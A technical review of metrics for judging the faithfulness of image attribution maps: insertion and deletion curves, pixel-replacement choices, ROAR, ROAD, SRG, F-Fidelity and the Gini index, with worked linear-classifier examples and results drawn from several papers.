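The ranking 1, 2, 3 has the best insertion score, but its top two pixels are not the best pair to keep. The ranking 2, 1, 3 has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. The best sets to remove are nested here (pixel 2, then pixels 2 and 1), but the best sets to keep are not.

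Under the usual MoRF order, the areas under the insertion and deletion curves need not add up to 1, as the table shows, and deletion requires its own nesting condition. Møller and colleagues extend their insertion result to deletion by arguing that, with the same replacement value, each area is 1 minus the other. Their formula for the deletion curve removes the top-ranked pixels last, which is the LeRF order, so the argument does not cover MoRF deletion.

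They concede that monotonicity is probably unrealistic for many real models, but argue that anyone who presents a single graded map already assumes it, since otherwise each number of pixels would need its own map. That is a fair point about heatmaps in general. It also means that a poor curve may be due to the limits of any single ranking, in which case no attribution method could do much better.

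### Maps trained to score well

Because the test produces a score, researchers can also train a system to improve that score. Møller and colleagues do this with Ra-NEM, a second neural network that predicts a map from the classifier's internal activations. During training, they pick a random number k, keep the k highest-scored pixels, and replace the others with black, blur or noise. They then adjust Ra-NEM to keep the probability of the predicted class high. Because k varies over the whole range, the average result estimates the area under the insertion curve. Sorting has no useful gradient, so they add random noise to the pixel scores and use a smooth approximation of the cut-off when computing the adjustments.

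Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 images and tested on 1,000 others, using four classifiers. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | NEMt, 0.440 |
| ViT | 0.506 | Integrated Gradients, 0.456 |
| VGG-16 | 0.395 | RISE, 0.532 |

NEMt is an earlier method of the same family, trained to mark a set of important pixels without ranking all of them. Ra-NEM leads on three of the four classifiers, but its leads over RISE on ResNet-50 and over Integrated Gradients on ViT were not significant at p < 0.001, as most of the other comparisons were. In five further training runs on ResNet-50, it scored between 0.581 and 0.602, always above RISE. On VGG-16 it came fifth. The researchers suspect it ranked lower there because it predicts each map in one pass and,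 unlike most of its competitors, doesn't test the classifier's output on the image at hand.

Once a method has been trained on a metric, a high score on that metric is weaker evidence that its maps are faithful. The separate test images show that what Ra-NEM learned carries over to new pictures, but they can't show that the metric measures the right thing, because training and testing use the same definition of success. As the review's mountain dog example shows, deleting the sensitive pixels a map picks out can make the output collapse while the animal remains in full view, and training for steep curves can reward such maps. Training with three kinds of replacement makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one of them, but doesn't rule it out.

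Møller and colleagues reply that optimising these curves directly is principled if one accepts them as a definition of faithfulness. That is reasonable for finding which pixels keep the output high, but it doesn't help someone who uses the curves as indirect evidence that a map describes how the network works.

Results on tests outside the training objective are more informative. When the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely (the average rank correlation between old and new maps was 0.05), so the maps depend on the model. On ResNet-50, changing the class took 17% of pixels with Ra-NEM and 24% with RISE, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from almost the same experiment as the deletion curve.

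A method that does well on one version of the test can do less well on another. SEAMS is designed to preserve the model's output with few pixels. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels on ViT-B/16, SEAMS retained a class probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the next best method. The same maps ranked fourth under MoRF, which deletes the most relevant pixels first.

On 100 images, going from 50 to 500 optimisation steps raised the LeRF area from 64.9 to 68.3 but lowered the probability retained with 10% of the pixels from 79.6% to 73.1%. The researchers explain that longer optimisation makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels.

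They also tested masks on a network that was not used to produce them. With 10% of the pixels, masks made for ViT-S/16 retained a class probability of 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 43.9% for randomly scattered pixels and 28.1% for Integrated Gradients. SEAMS is therefore unlikely to be merely exploiting peculiarities of one network. But masks made separately for the two networks overlap very little, so ConvNeXt-Tiny can evidently recognise the object from pixels that its own mask would leave out. The transfer test therefore shows that the chosen pixels contain useful evidence for the class, but not whether ViT-S/16 relied on them when classifying the whole image.

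An optimised map can also serve as a benchmark for other methods. On ConvNeXt, RISE scored 0.253 and Ra-NEM scored 0.468, so a much better ranking than RISE's exists. On VGG-16, RISE scored higher than Ra-NEM, so Ra-NEM's score is only a lower bound on the best possible score. A table that listed chance level, the method's own score and the best score found by direct optimisation would be far more informative than the method's score alone.

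## What replaces the deleted pixels

A classifier needs a value at every position in the image, so a program deletes a pixel by overwriting it with another value, such as black, grey, the average colour of the data set or the pixel's value in a blurred copy of the image. The choice of value can change which attribution map scores best.

### Replacement values in a linear classifier

If a linear classifier gives pixel i the weight w_i, overwriting its value x_i with r changes the output by

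w_i × (r − x_i)

When a pixel is black (0), replacing it with black changes nothing, whatever its weight. Replacing it with mid-grey (0.5) changes the output by half the weight. For example, suppose pixel 1 of the four-pixel image is black and the other three are white. Replacing pixel 1 with black makes it look irrelevant, although it has the largest weight. Replacing it with grey raises the output by 2, a larger change than replacing any other pixel with grey causes.

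The replacement value can also change the best order of removal. In the following version of the image, pixel 1 has the value 0.6.

| Pixel | Weight | Value | Fall in output with black | Fall in output with grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The deletion score is lowest when the pixels whose removal most reduces the classifier's output are deleted first. The best order is therefore 2, 1, 3, 4 when deleted pixels are replaced with black, but 2, 3, 4, 1 when they are replaced with grey, so pixel 1 drops from second place to last.

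For a linear classifier, replacing pixel i with the value r lowers the output by w_i × (x_i − r). Integrated Gradients gives the pixel this same score when every pixel of its reference image has the value r. The replacement value therefore determines which version of Integrated Gradients scores best on the deletion metric.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, state two results of this kind. The first, Proposition 3.1, concerns black replacement. Let d be the number of pixels, u_k the pixel removed at step k, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after k removals. The pixel removed at step k is missing from d − k + 1 of the d outputs that follow, so

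Σ_{k=1}^{d} f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) = d f(x) − Σ_{k=1}^{d} (d − k + 1) w_{u_k} x_{u_k}

The total is smallest when the pixels with the largest products of weight and value are deleted first. For a linear classifier, Integrated Gradients with a black reference image, occlusion with black, RISE, and the gradient multiplied by the input all rank the pixels in this order, so all four are optimal. The printed proof drops the minus sign, but its conclusion is correct.

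Proposition 3.2 replaces black with noise. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel and concludes that the best maps are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Here the sign does matter. The noise averages +½, so each removal changes the expected output by +½w_i, and the expected total is

d f(x) + ½ Σ_{k=1}^{d} (d − k + 1) w_{u_k}

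The expected deletion curve is lowest when the pixels with the smallest weights are deleted first, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. In the all-white four-pixel example, ignoring the upper limit on pixel values, Map A's order gives expected outputs of 10, 12, 13.5, 14.5 and 15. Map C's order gives 10, 10.5, 11.5, 13 and 15, a better deletion curve. The gradient's order would be optimal if the noise had a negative average, and all orders would give the same expected curve if the average were zero.

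The main argument of Picard and colleagues still holds after the correction. For the same classifier and image, Map A scores best with black replacement and Map C scores best with brightening noise. Their corollary for insertion needs the same reversal. Their proposition also assumes that noise is added to the pixel, whereas in their experiments it overwrites the pixel. In a linear classifier, overwriting a pixel with this noise has the same expected effect as overwriting it with mid-grey.

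### Eleven replacements on ImageNet

Nobody can work out the best order for a deep network so easily, so Picard and colleagues tested the effect of the replacement directly. They took a ResNet50 trained on the photo collection ImageNet, more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 validation images, and computed deletion scores with different replacements. The full set had eleven:

- four single colours: black, a random colour, and the mean and median colours of the data set;
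- the average colour of the image itself;
- two kinds of random noise, uniform and normal;
- two ways of shuffling the removed pixels, across the whole image or only locally;
- two ways of scrambling the image's frequencies, by their strength or by their phase (how the wave patterns line up).

The deletion ranking changed greatly from one replacement to another. It was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, in a test with nine replacements and 6,000 maps. A researcher who wanted a particular method to come first could therefore look for a replacement that favours it, and readers could not tell this from the deletion score alone.

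Researchers measured two properties of replacements to find out what makes a good one. The first is how much information the replacement removes, measured by the fall in the network's logits as the replacement spreads over the image. The second is how unfamiliar the altered image is, measured by the distance between the network's internal features for that image and those for the nearest training image. A large distance means the image is off-distribution, or unlike those the network was trained on.

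None of the eleven replacements did well at both removing information and keeping the images close to the training data. Those that removed more information pushed the images further from that data. The network even predicted a class with high confidence for some uniform or scrambled images that contained nothing a person would recognise.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) had already observed both sides of this problem in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways, and measured how often the network Inception-v3 still classified the bird correctly.

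| Filling | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Original image | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting uses a second network, the inpainter, to fill the hole with plausible background. Blur clearly leaves much of the bird behind, but noise can't remove more of the bird than a good inpainter does, since both replace every original pixel in the hole. Accuracy may be lower with noise because noise also damages the rest of the prediction, or because some inpainted images contain bird-like remnants. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

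### Why insertion rankings look stable

In Picard and colleagues' ResNet50 results, the insertion rankings changed far less than the deletion rankings. This does not necessarily make insertion the better metric, because about 80% of its score came from off-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to the distribution.

Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the replacement, and many of its steps still have large replaced areas. Picard and colleagues attribute the stable rankings to this unfamiliar start. In their view, the methods that score best are those that bring the image back towards the training data in the fewest steps, and the same methods can do this from many different starting images. The ranking may then be consistent without measuring faithfulness. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately,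 for example by comparing maps that bring images back equally fast. Insertion was somewhat less stable on the vision transformer.

Most of a deletion score can come from familiar images even if a large part of the difference between two methods comes from unfamiliar ones, so the 80% figure for deletion is less reassuring than it seems. The area under a curve accumulates mostly where the curve is high. In the four-pixel example, the first two removals contribute 83% of the area under Map A's deletion curve, but the last two contribute half of the gap between Map A and Map C.

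### A replacement made for the network

Picard and colleagues argue that people choose black or grey because these look empty to a person, but the replacement should be empty for the network. They therefore search for an image that brings every value in the network's penultimate layer as close to zero as possible. With those values at zero, the final layer outputs only its fixed bias terms.

To keep the result close to natural images, they fix the strength r of each frequency at its average in the data set and adjust only the phases φ:

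φ* = argmin_φ ‖ f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})) ‖²

F⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into an image, and f_ℓ is the network up to the penultimate layer. Each network needs its own replacement image, which is then used for every photograph. The images produced for nine networks looked very different from one another.

The new replacement removed more information than the others for a given degree of unfamiliarity. This is an improvement on their two criteria, but it doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct. They also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. The penultimate layer's activations are near zero for the complete image, but when the test pastes only part of it into a photograph, that part may still contribute to them.

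Picard and colleagues object to inpainting the deleted pixels because the inpainter can put the evidence back. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An accurate map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, but the inpainter fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene. The network's output hardly falls, and the accurate map gets a poor score. They also show that a random mask and a structured mask can lead to nearly the same inpainted picture, and so to the same deletion score. They therefore want the replacement to be independent of the image, although they accept that better inpainters might be suitable in the future.

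### Unfamiliar images and revealing shapes

Two faults can distort the test. The classifier's output may fall because the altered image is unfamiliar, even if the removed pixels were unimportant. The shape of the removed region may also reveal the class after all the useful pixels are gone.

An example from Agarwal and Nguyen shows how much an image's unfamiliarity may lower the probability a network gives the correct class. For a photograph of a freight car, that probability was 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered it to 0.391. Greying out irregular pieces of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still visible. The background may have held some of the evidence for the class, but it is unlikely to have held nearly all of it.

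Scattered removals are especially damaging because they leave small, isolated fragments of the picture. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the falling curve partly to this isolation and partly to the information lost with the pixels. Because of the isolation effect, meaningless maps can score well. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) included a map of random noise in their comparison. Its deletion score, averaged over three data sets and five networks, was 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. The scores vary widely between networks and data sets, but a useful test should still separate Grad-CAM from noise more clearly.

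Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, analysed how the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. In their example, a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the test blacks it out. The black area is still on the left or the right, so a network that has learned to detect such areas can classify the image correctly every time.

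They describe this with mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask (which pixels were removed) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits how accurate a new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information the image adds once the mask is known, and the test should measure this term. The second term is the information the mask gives by itself. The last term is the information the mask would add if the altered image were already known.

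In the left-or-right example, the class is worth one bit of information. The remaining pixels add no information, so the first term is 0, and the mask fully reveals the class, so the second is 1. The black hole makes the mask visible in the altered image, so the last term is 0 and the image still reveals the full bit. If the filling hid the hole perfectly, the last term would be 1 and the total would be 0, as it should be.

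To measure this leakage, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks without any pixel values. They used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and eight attribution methods based on Integrated Gradients and another gradient method. With masks from a version of Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy inputs, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

Leakage is mainly a problem when someone trains a new network on the altered images, because that network can learn to predict the class from the holes. The original network was not trained on these images, but it may still recognise an outline. A grey bird-shaped hole looks like a bird's silhouette, which may explain some of the 13.3% of birds that Inception-v3 still recognised after greying.

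### Retraining after each removal

In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove and Retrain), the first well-known fix for the problem that images with deleted pixels are unfamiliar to the network. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from all the images, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy, then repeats this with a larger share of pixels removed. The altered images are familiar to the new network because it saw such images during training. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should fall quickly. Several popular methods did hardly better than random rankings in this test.

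ROAR is slow because it trains a separate series of networks for each attribution method. Even on the small images of CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues needed 5,986 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 34 seconds without retraining.

Retraining also changes what the metric measures. A map is supposed to explain one particular network, but ROAR measures whether any information about the class remains for a new one. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their eyes, and the map correctly ranks the eyes first. Once the eyes are deleted, the new network can learn to use the ears instead, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor score. The score measures where the data set holds information about the class, which may be useful to know, rather than how faithful the map is to the original network.

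The leakage found by Rong and colleagues adds to this problem. Under MoRF (most relevant first), a map that outlines the object precisely can leave a hole whose shape reveals the object. This keeps the new network's accuracy high, so ROAR may penalise the map for being precise.

### Filling the gaps from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues responded in 2022 with ROAD (Remove and Debias), which hides the mask by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing values together as a system of linear equations. It then adds a little random noise so that the filled pixels aren't exact averages, which a network could detect.

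A small network trained to tell filled pixels from original ones made almost no mistakes when the filling was a single colour. It made many more when the filling was an average of neighbouring pixels, so averaging hides the mask much better, though not perfectly.

The new filling also made the rankings of the eight attribution methods agree more closely. The following table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

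| Rankings compared | Single colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Retraining the classifier hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods once the deleted pixels were filled in better, so Rong and colleagues stopped retraining. One evaluation then took 42 seconds, or 0.7% of the time that ROAR needed.

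The agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that the ranking is right, because two tests can share the same error. MoRF and LeRF should sometimes disagree, as in the example of the dog with two eyes. Rong and colleagues also say that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

Neighbour averages also have the opposite weakness to black, because they can restore much of the removed content, particularly when the removed pixels are scattered. A map of scattered dots may get a poor MoRF score because the filling repairs the image, whereas a map with one large spot leaves a hole too big to repair. Trędowicz and colleagues still filled removed pixels from their neighbours in 2026.

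### Combining both removal orders

Bluecher and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, kept the ordinary replacements and changed the score instead. Their symmetric relevance gain is the area under the LeRF curve minus the area under the MoRF curve:

SRG = area(LeRF) − area(MoRF)

A higher SRG is better. In the original four-pixel example, Map A scores 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25 and Map C scores −0.25. A random order scores 0 on average under any replacement, because reversing a random order gives another random order. A table of SRG values therefore doesn't need a separate random baseline.

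The subtraction can also cancel some of the drop in output caused by unfamiliar images. Suppose blacking out 30% of an image lowers the output by 0.2 only because black areas are unfamiliar. If this happens in both deletion orders, the 0.2 disappears from the difference. It doesn't fully disappear if the drop depends on where the black pixels are. The top 30% of a map may form one solid block while the bottom 30% is scattered around the edges, and one of the resulting images can be much more unfamiliar than the other.

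Bluecher and colleagues compared six attribution methods and reported consistent rankings across 40 ways of replacing pixels. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 replacements on a ResNet50V2, and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement. They suggest that the earlier study used mostly mild replacements, which keep images familiar but remove little information. Comparing 12 methods instead of six also creates more pairs with similar scores, which can swap places in the ranking.

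The two findings are compatible, because SRG can be stable across mild replacements but unstable once harsher ones are included. SRG requires computing only one extra curve, but evaluations that use it still need to report the replacement. Møller and colleagues' 2026 score, insertion minus deletion, has the same form when both curves use the same replacement.

### Tiny changes instead of removal

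Nieradzik and colleagues avoid large alterations. They begin with an adversarial perturbation, a change too small to see but designed to make the classifier fail. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, they raise or lower every colour value by 1, using the gradient to choose the direction that should worsen the prediction. They then undo the changes one by one, starting with the pixels that the map ranks highest. If the map is good, the class probability should recover quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better.

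As a check, they added random noise and an edge detector that ignores the classifier, two maps that should do badly. They wanted noise to rank last and the edge detector second to last in each of 15 combinations of data set and network.

| Test | Noise last | Edge detector second to last | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with black | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0.236 |
| Insertion into black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0.353 |
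| Insertion into blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.432 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.466 |

The last column is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, averaged over pairs of the 15 combinations. The adversarial test clearly passes the check, but its rankings agree only slightly more than those of insertion into blur.

This test measures how sensitive the output is to small pixel changes, rather than the effect of deleting pixels. In a linear classifier, changing pixel i by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction lowers the output by ε × |w_i|, where w_i is the pixel's weight. The pixel's own value has no effect, so a dark grey pixel counts as much as a white one with the same weight. The best possible map under this test is therefore the size of the gradient, which the attack also used to choose its changes. SmoothGrad scored highest on average (0.562), followed by the plain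 gradient (0.544). This ranking may reflect the design of the test more than the faithfulness of the maps.

The test also has the same weakness as the gradient under saturation. It would rate a saturated pixel as unimportant even if blacking it out removed almost the whole output.

Nieradzik and colleagues also found that their curve rose at 96.7% of steps, compared with 67.1% for insertion into black, and took this as a sign that the images stay familiar to the classifier. But the curve should rise steadily whichever pixels the map ranks first, because every change was chosen to hurt the prediction and undoing any of them should help. The test is useful for comparing maps of local sensitivity, though it requires access to the network's gradients and can't use images on which the attack fails.

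### Fine-tuning with random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) returned to training but made it independent of the attribution maps. It fine-tunes the original network on images with random pixels or patches removed, up to a fixed share β. The network adapts to missing pixels but can't learn what a particular method's masks reveal, because those masks aren't used in training. One round of fine-tuning serves all attribution methods, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

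The evaluation then stays within the limits of that training. It removes a random selection of the top-ranked pixels, never more than the share β of the whole image. For example, β = 10% allows about 5,000 removals in an image of 224 × 224 pixels. If the map marks the top 20%, or about 10,000 pixels, the test removes at most half of them. It compares the accuracy before and after removal, and does the same for the low-ranked pixels.

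To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded an attribution method's maps with increasing amounts of random noise. A good test should rank the maps from least to most degraded. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests on images, text and time series. The ordinary test without fine-tuning sometimes ranked completely random maps above maps that agreed with the known correct answer.

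This check is sensible and has a known answer, but it shows only that the test detects noise added to a map. It doesn't show that the test can choose correctly between, say, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, whose errors are not random noise. The random masks also match the evaluation masks better in how many pixels they remove than in where they remove them. Removing half the pixels from one small region leaves a denser cluster of holes than removing the same number from all over the image. Fine-tuning also changes the network, presumably less than retraining from scratch would, so it is not quite the one that the maps explain. A careful study would check that the fine-tuned network's maps stay much the same.

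### Replacement effects in 2026

The choice of replacement also affects comparisons on newer networks. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) proposes an attribution method for VMamba, an image classifier that reads an image as several long sequences. When pixels were replaced with the mean colour, the new method did significantly better than an existing one, MambaLRP, on both sizes of the network. When they were replaced with blur, the two methods were statistically equivalent on the larger network, and the new method was only shown to be no worse on the smaller one.

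A matched random control can help separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, use one for systems that detect unusual events in video. They describe each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, regenerate the system's input with part of the graph missing, and measure the change in its score. Removing the chains that lead to outcomes changed the scores of all six systems far more than removing the same number of random items, although the random removal altered the input about as much. The difference is therefore hard to attribute to unfamiliar input. Pixel deletion could use the same control, with a check that random removals are as unfamiliar to the network as removals based on the map.

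A medical study shows how a poor replacement can hide the difference between a good map and chance. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They used 116 scans and compared four ways of deleting pixels. "Black" and "white" were extreme values outside the range of the test scans, and the third replacement was the darkest value in each scan. The fourth method, attention masking, uses no replacement value. A transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from them, and attention masking excludes the deleted patches from that calculation.

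Here are the deletion scores for a random order and four of the attribution methods (lower is better):

| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

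When deleted patches were replaced with black, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat a random order by 0.176, using the same maps. The extreme values of black patches evidently ruined the prediction wherever the patches were, so the order of deletion hardly mattered.

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the two best methods, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM, depends on the replacement. The order of the methods' average scores does change, but the averages never differ by more than 0.010, and their confidence intervals always overlap. The change in the gap between the maps and chance is much stronger evidence that the replacement matters. If well-established methods do no better than a random order with a particular replacement, the replacement is probably the cause.

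They prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely and leaves the other values unchanged. But it works only for transformers, and a scan with half its patches missing may still be unlike anything in the training data. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the comparison would be worth repeating with a more accurate one.

The study mentions that the size of the removed areas can also affect the result, but it doesn't compare different sizes. Larger patches leave fewer isolated fragments, but they also remove pixels with very different scores at the same time. Measuring the effect of patch size would require repeating the comparison with several sizes and the same replacement.

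## The Gini index as a measure of compactness

Map A (4, 3, 2, 1) and Map B (64, 27, 8, 1) have the same deletion score because they rank the pixels in the same order. Their Gini indices differ because the index measures how unequally a map distributes attribution among its pixels. Economists introduced the index to measure wealth inequality. For an attribution map, pixels replace people, and the absolute values of their scores replace wealth.

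### The Lorenz curve

A map's Lorenz curve plots the cumulative share of the total attribution as pixels are added in order of absolute score, from lowest to highest. In Map A, the lowest-scored pixel accounts for 10% of the attribution, the lowest two for 30% and the lowest three for 60%.

| Share of pixels, lowest-scored first | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
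| Maps A and C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Map B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1 |
| One pixel holds everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When all scores are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more concentrated the attribution, the further the curve falls below this diagonal. The Gini index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve, or equivalently 1 minus twice the area under the curve. The area under the curve is 0.375 for Map A and 0.24 for Map B, so their Gini indices are 0.25 and 0.52.

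### The formula

Software usually computes the index directly from the sorted scores:

G = 1 − 2 Σ_{k=1}^{d} (v_(k) / ‖v‖₁) × ((d − k + 0.5) / d)

Here d is the number of pixels, v_(k) is the k-th smallest absolute score, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of all absolute scores. The first fraction is the pixel's share of the attribution, and the second is the weight of that share in the area under the Lorenz curve. Each pixel's share stays in the running total for the rest of the curve, so the lowest-scored pixels, which are added first, have the largest weights. The 0.5 appears because the curve rises in a sloped line at each pixel instead of jumping.

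For Map A, the sum is

0.1 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.375

and G = 1 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

If all scores are equal, G is 0. If only one pixel has a nonzero score, its weight is 0.5/d and G reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/d, which is 0.75 for four pixels and 0.99998 for a 224 × 224 image. G is undefined for a map that is zero everywhere, which Grad-CAM produces when none of its values is positive before the ReLU.

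A map that spreads its attribution evenly over a share p of the pixels and gives the rest none has a Gini index of G = 1 − p. This helps interpret values between the extremes. For example, a Gini index of 0.68 corresponds to an even spread over 32% of the image. A large map of random noise with independent, normally distributed values has a Gini index of about 0.41 rather than zero, because some values are much larger than others by chance.

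Map C contains the same four numbers as Map A, so it also scores 0.25, although it ranks the pixels in exactly the wrong order. Shuffling the scores of any map among its pixels leaves the Gini index unchanged, so the index cannot be used to tell whether a map is correct.

### Counting pixels or adding up scores

Simply counting the pixels with non-zero scores measures concentration poorly, because gradient methods rarely produce exact zeros and a score of 0.000001 counts as much as a score of 100. Maps A, B and C all have four non-zero pixels, so they get the same count. Counting only the scores above a threshold excludes tiny values, but the result then depends on the threshold and on the units of the map.

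The sum of the absolute scores (the ℓ1 norm) doesn't measure compactness either. The sums for maps A and B, 10 and 100, reflect the scale of the scores, not their spread. If a method satisfies completeness and no score is negative, the sum equals the change in the classifier's output, regardless of which pixels hold the attribution.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen measures of this kind for use in signal processing. They set out six criteria, four of which come from the economist Dalton's work on inequality. In terms of attribution maps, they are:

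- Robin Hood: moving some attribution from a higher-scored pixel to a lower-scored one, without reversing their order, lowers the measure.
- Scaling: multiplying every score by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding the same positive amount to every score lowers the measure, unless all scores were already equal.
- Cloning: joining the list of scores to an identical copy of itself changes nothing.
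- Bill Gates: once one pixel's score is large enough, raising it further raises the measure.
- Babies: adding pixels with a score of zero raises the measure.

Only the Gini index met all six criteria. The table below lists some of the other measures, each written so that a higher value means greater concentration.

| Measure | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|
| Number of zeros | Robin Hood, Rising Tide, Cloning, Bill Gates |
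| Sum of absolute scores, made negative | all except Rising Tide |
| Kurtosis (fourth powers over the square of the summed squares) | Robin Hood, Cloning, Babies |
| ℓ2/ℓ1 (root of the summed squares over the sum) | Cloning, Babies |
| Hoyer measure (ℓ2/ℓ1 adjusted for the number of pixels) | Cloning |
| Gini index | none |

Hurley and Rickard also mistakenly list ℓ2/ℓ1 as failing Rising Tide. In their own test case, adding 0.5 to each of the scores 1, 3 and 5 lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires. Any measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling must also meet Rising Tide, because adding a constant and then scaling back to the old total has the same effect as a series of Robin Hood transfers. Hurley and Rickard themselves prove that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies. The six criteria therefore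 reduce to Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning.

Cloning matters when maps have different numbers of pixels, for example after someone enlarges one of them. If all the maps have the same size, the Hoyer measure meets every criterion that applies, as Hurley and Rickard acknowledge, so the criteria give no reason to prefer the Gini index. They do give a good reason to avoid counts and sums.

Because of Rising Tide, a map's Gini index can change when software rescales the map for display. The simplified version of RISE described earlier gives the four pixels scores of 7, 6.5, 6 and 5.5, with a Gini index of 0.05. Subtracting the minimum leaves 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and raises the index to 0.42. The same subtraction also raises map A's index to 0.42. Two papers could therefore report very different values for the same method just because one used rescaled maps.

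All fifteen measures also use only the size of each value and ignore the order of the list, and Hurley and Rickard treat both properties as basic requirements. Ignoring order suits a signal whose coefficients have no correct order. For attribution maps, it means that all fifteen measures give Maps A and C the same score.

### Adversarial training and sparser maps

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020, introduced the Gini index to attribution maps to test whether networks trained to resist attacks also have more concentrated maps. Adversarial training replaces each training image with a copy in which an attack has changed every pixel value by up to a small amount ε, in the direction that most increases the network's error.

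Their argument starts with a one-layer network, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The network is right when y(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d) is positive, and the attack does the most damage by moving every input against the label:

δ_i = −y × sign(w_i) × ε

This lowers the weighted sum, measured in the direction of the correct label, by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). A weight on input i is useful to the extent that the input varies with the label, which Chalasani and colleagues measure by a_i, the average of y × x_i after centring the inputs. Under attack, a weight with the right sign has a net benefit of roughly |a_i| − ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and |a_i| is 0.5 for one input and 0.05 for another. The first input's weight has a net benefit of 0.4, so training can keep increasing it. The second's has a net benefit of −0.05, so training pushes it towards zero.

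In a one-layer network, the Integrated Gradients score of input i is proportional to (x_i − x′_i)w_i, where x′ is the reference image. A weight near zero therefore gives a score near zero, and a network with few large weights has concentrated attribution maps. The proof covers only one-layer networks. Applying it to a single input also requires that the input be independent of the others given the label, which is unlikely for neighbouring pixels.

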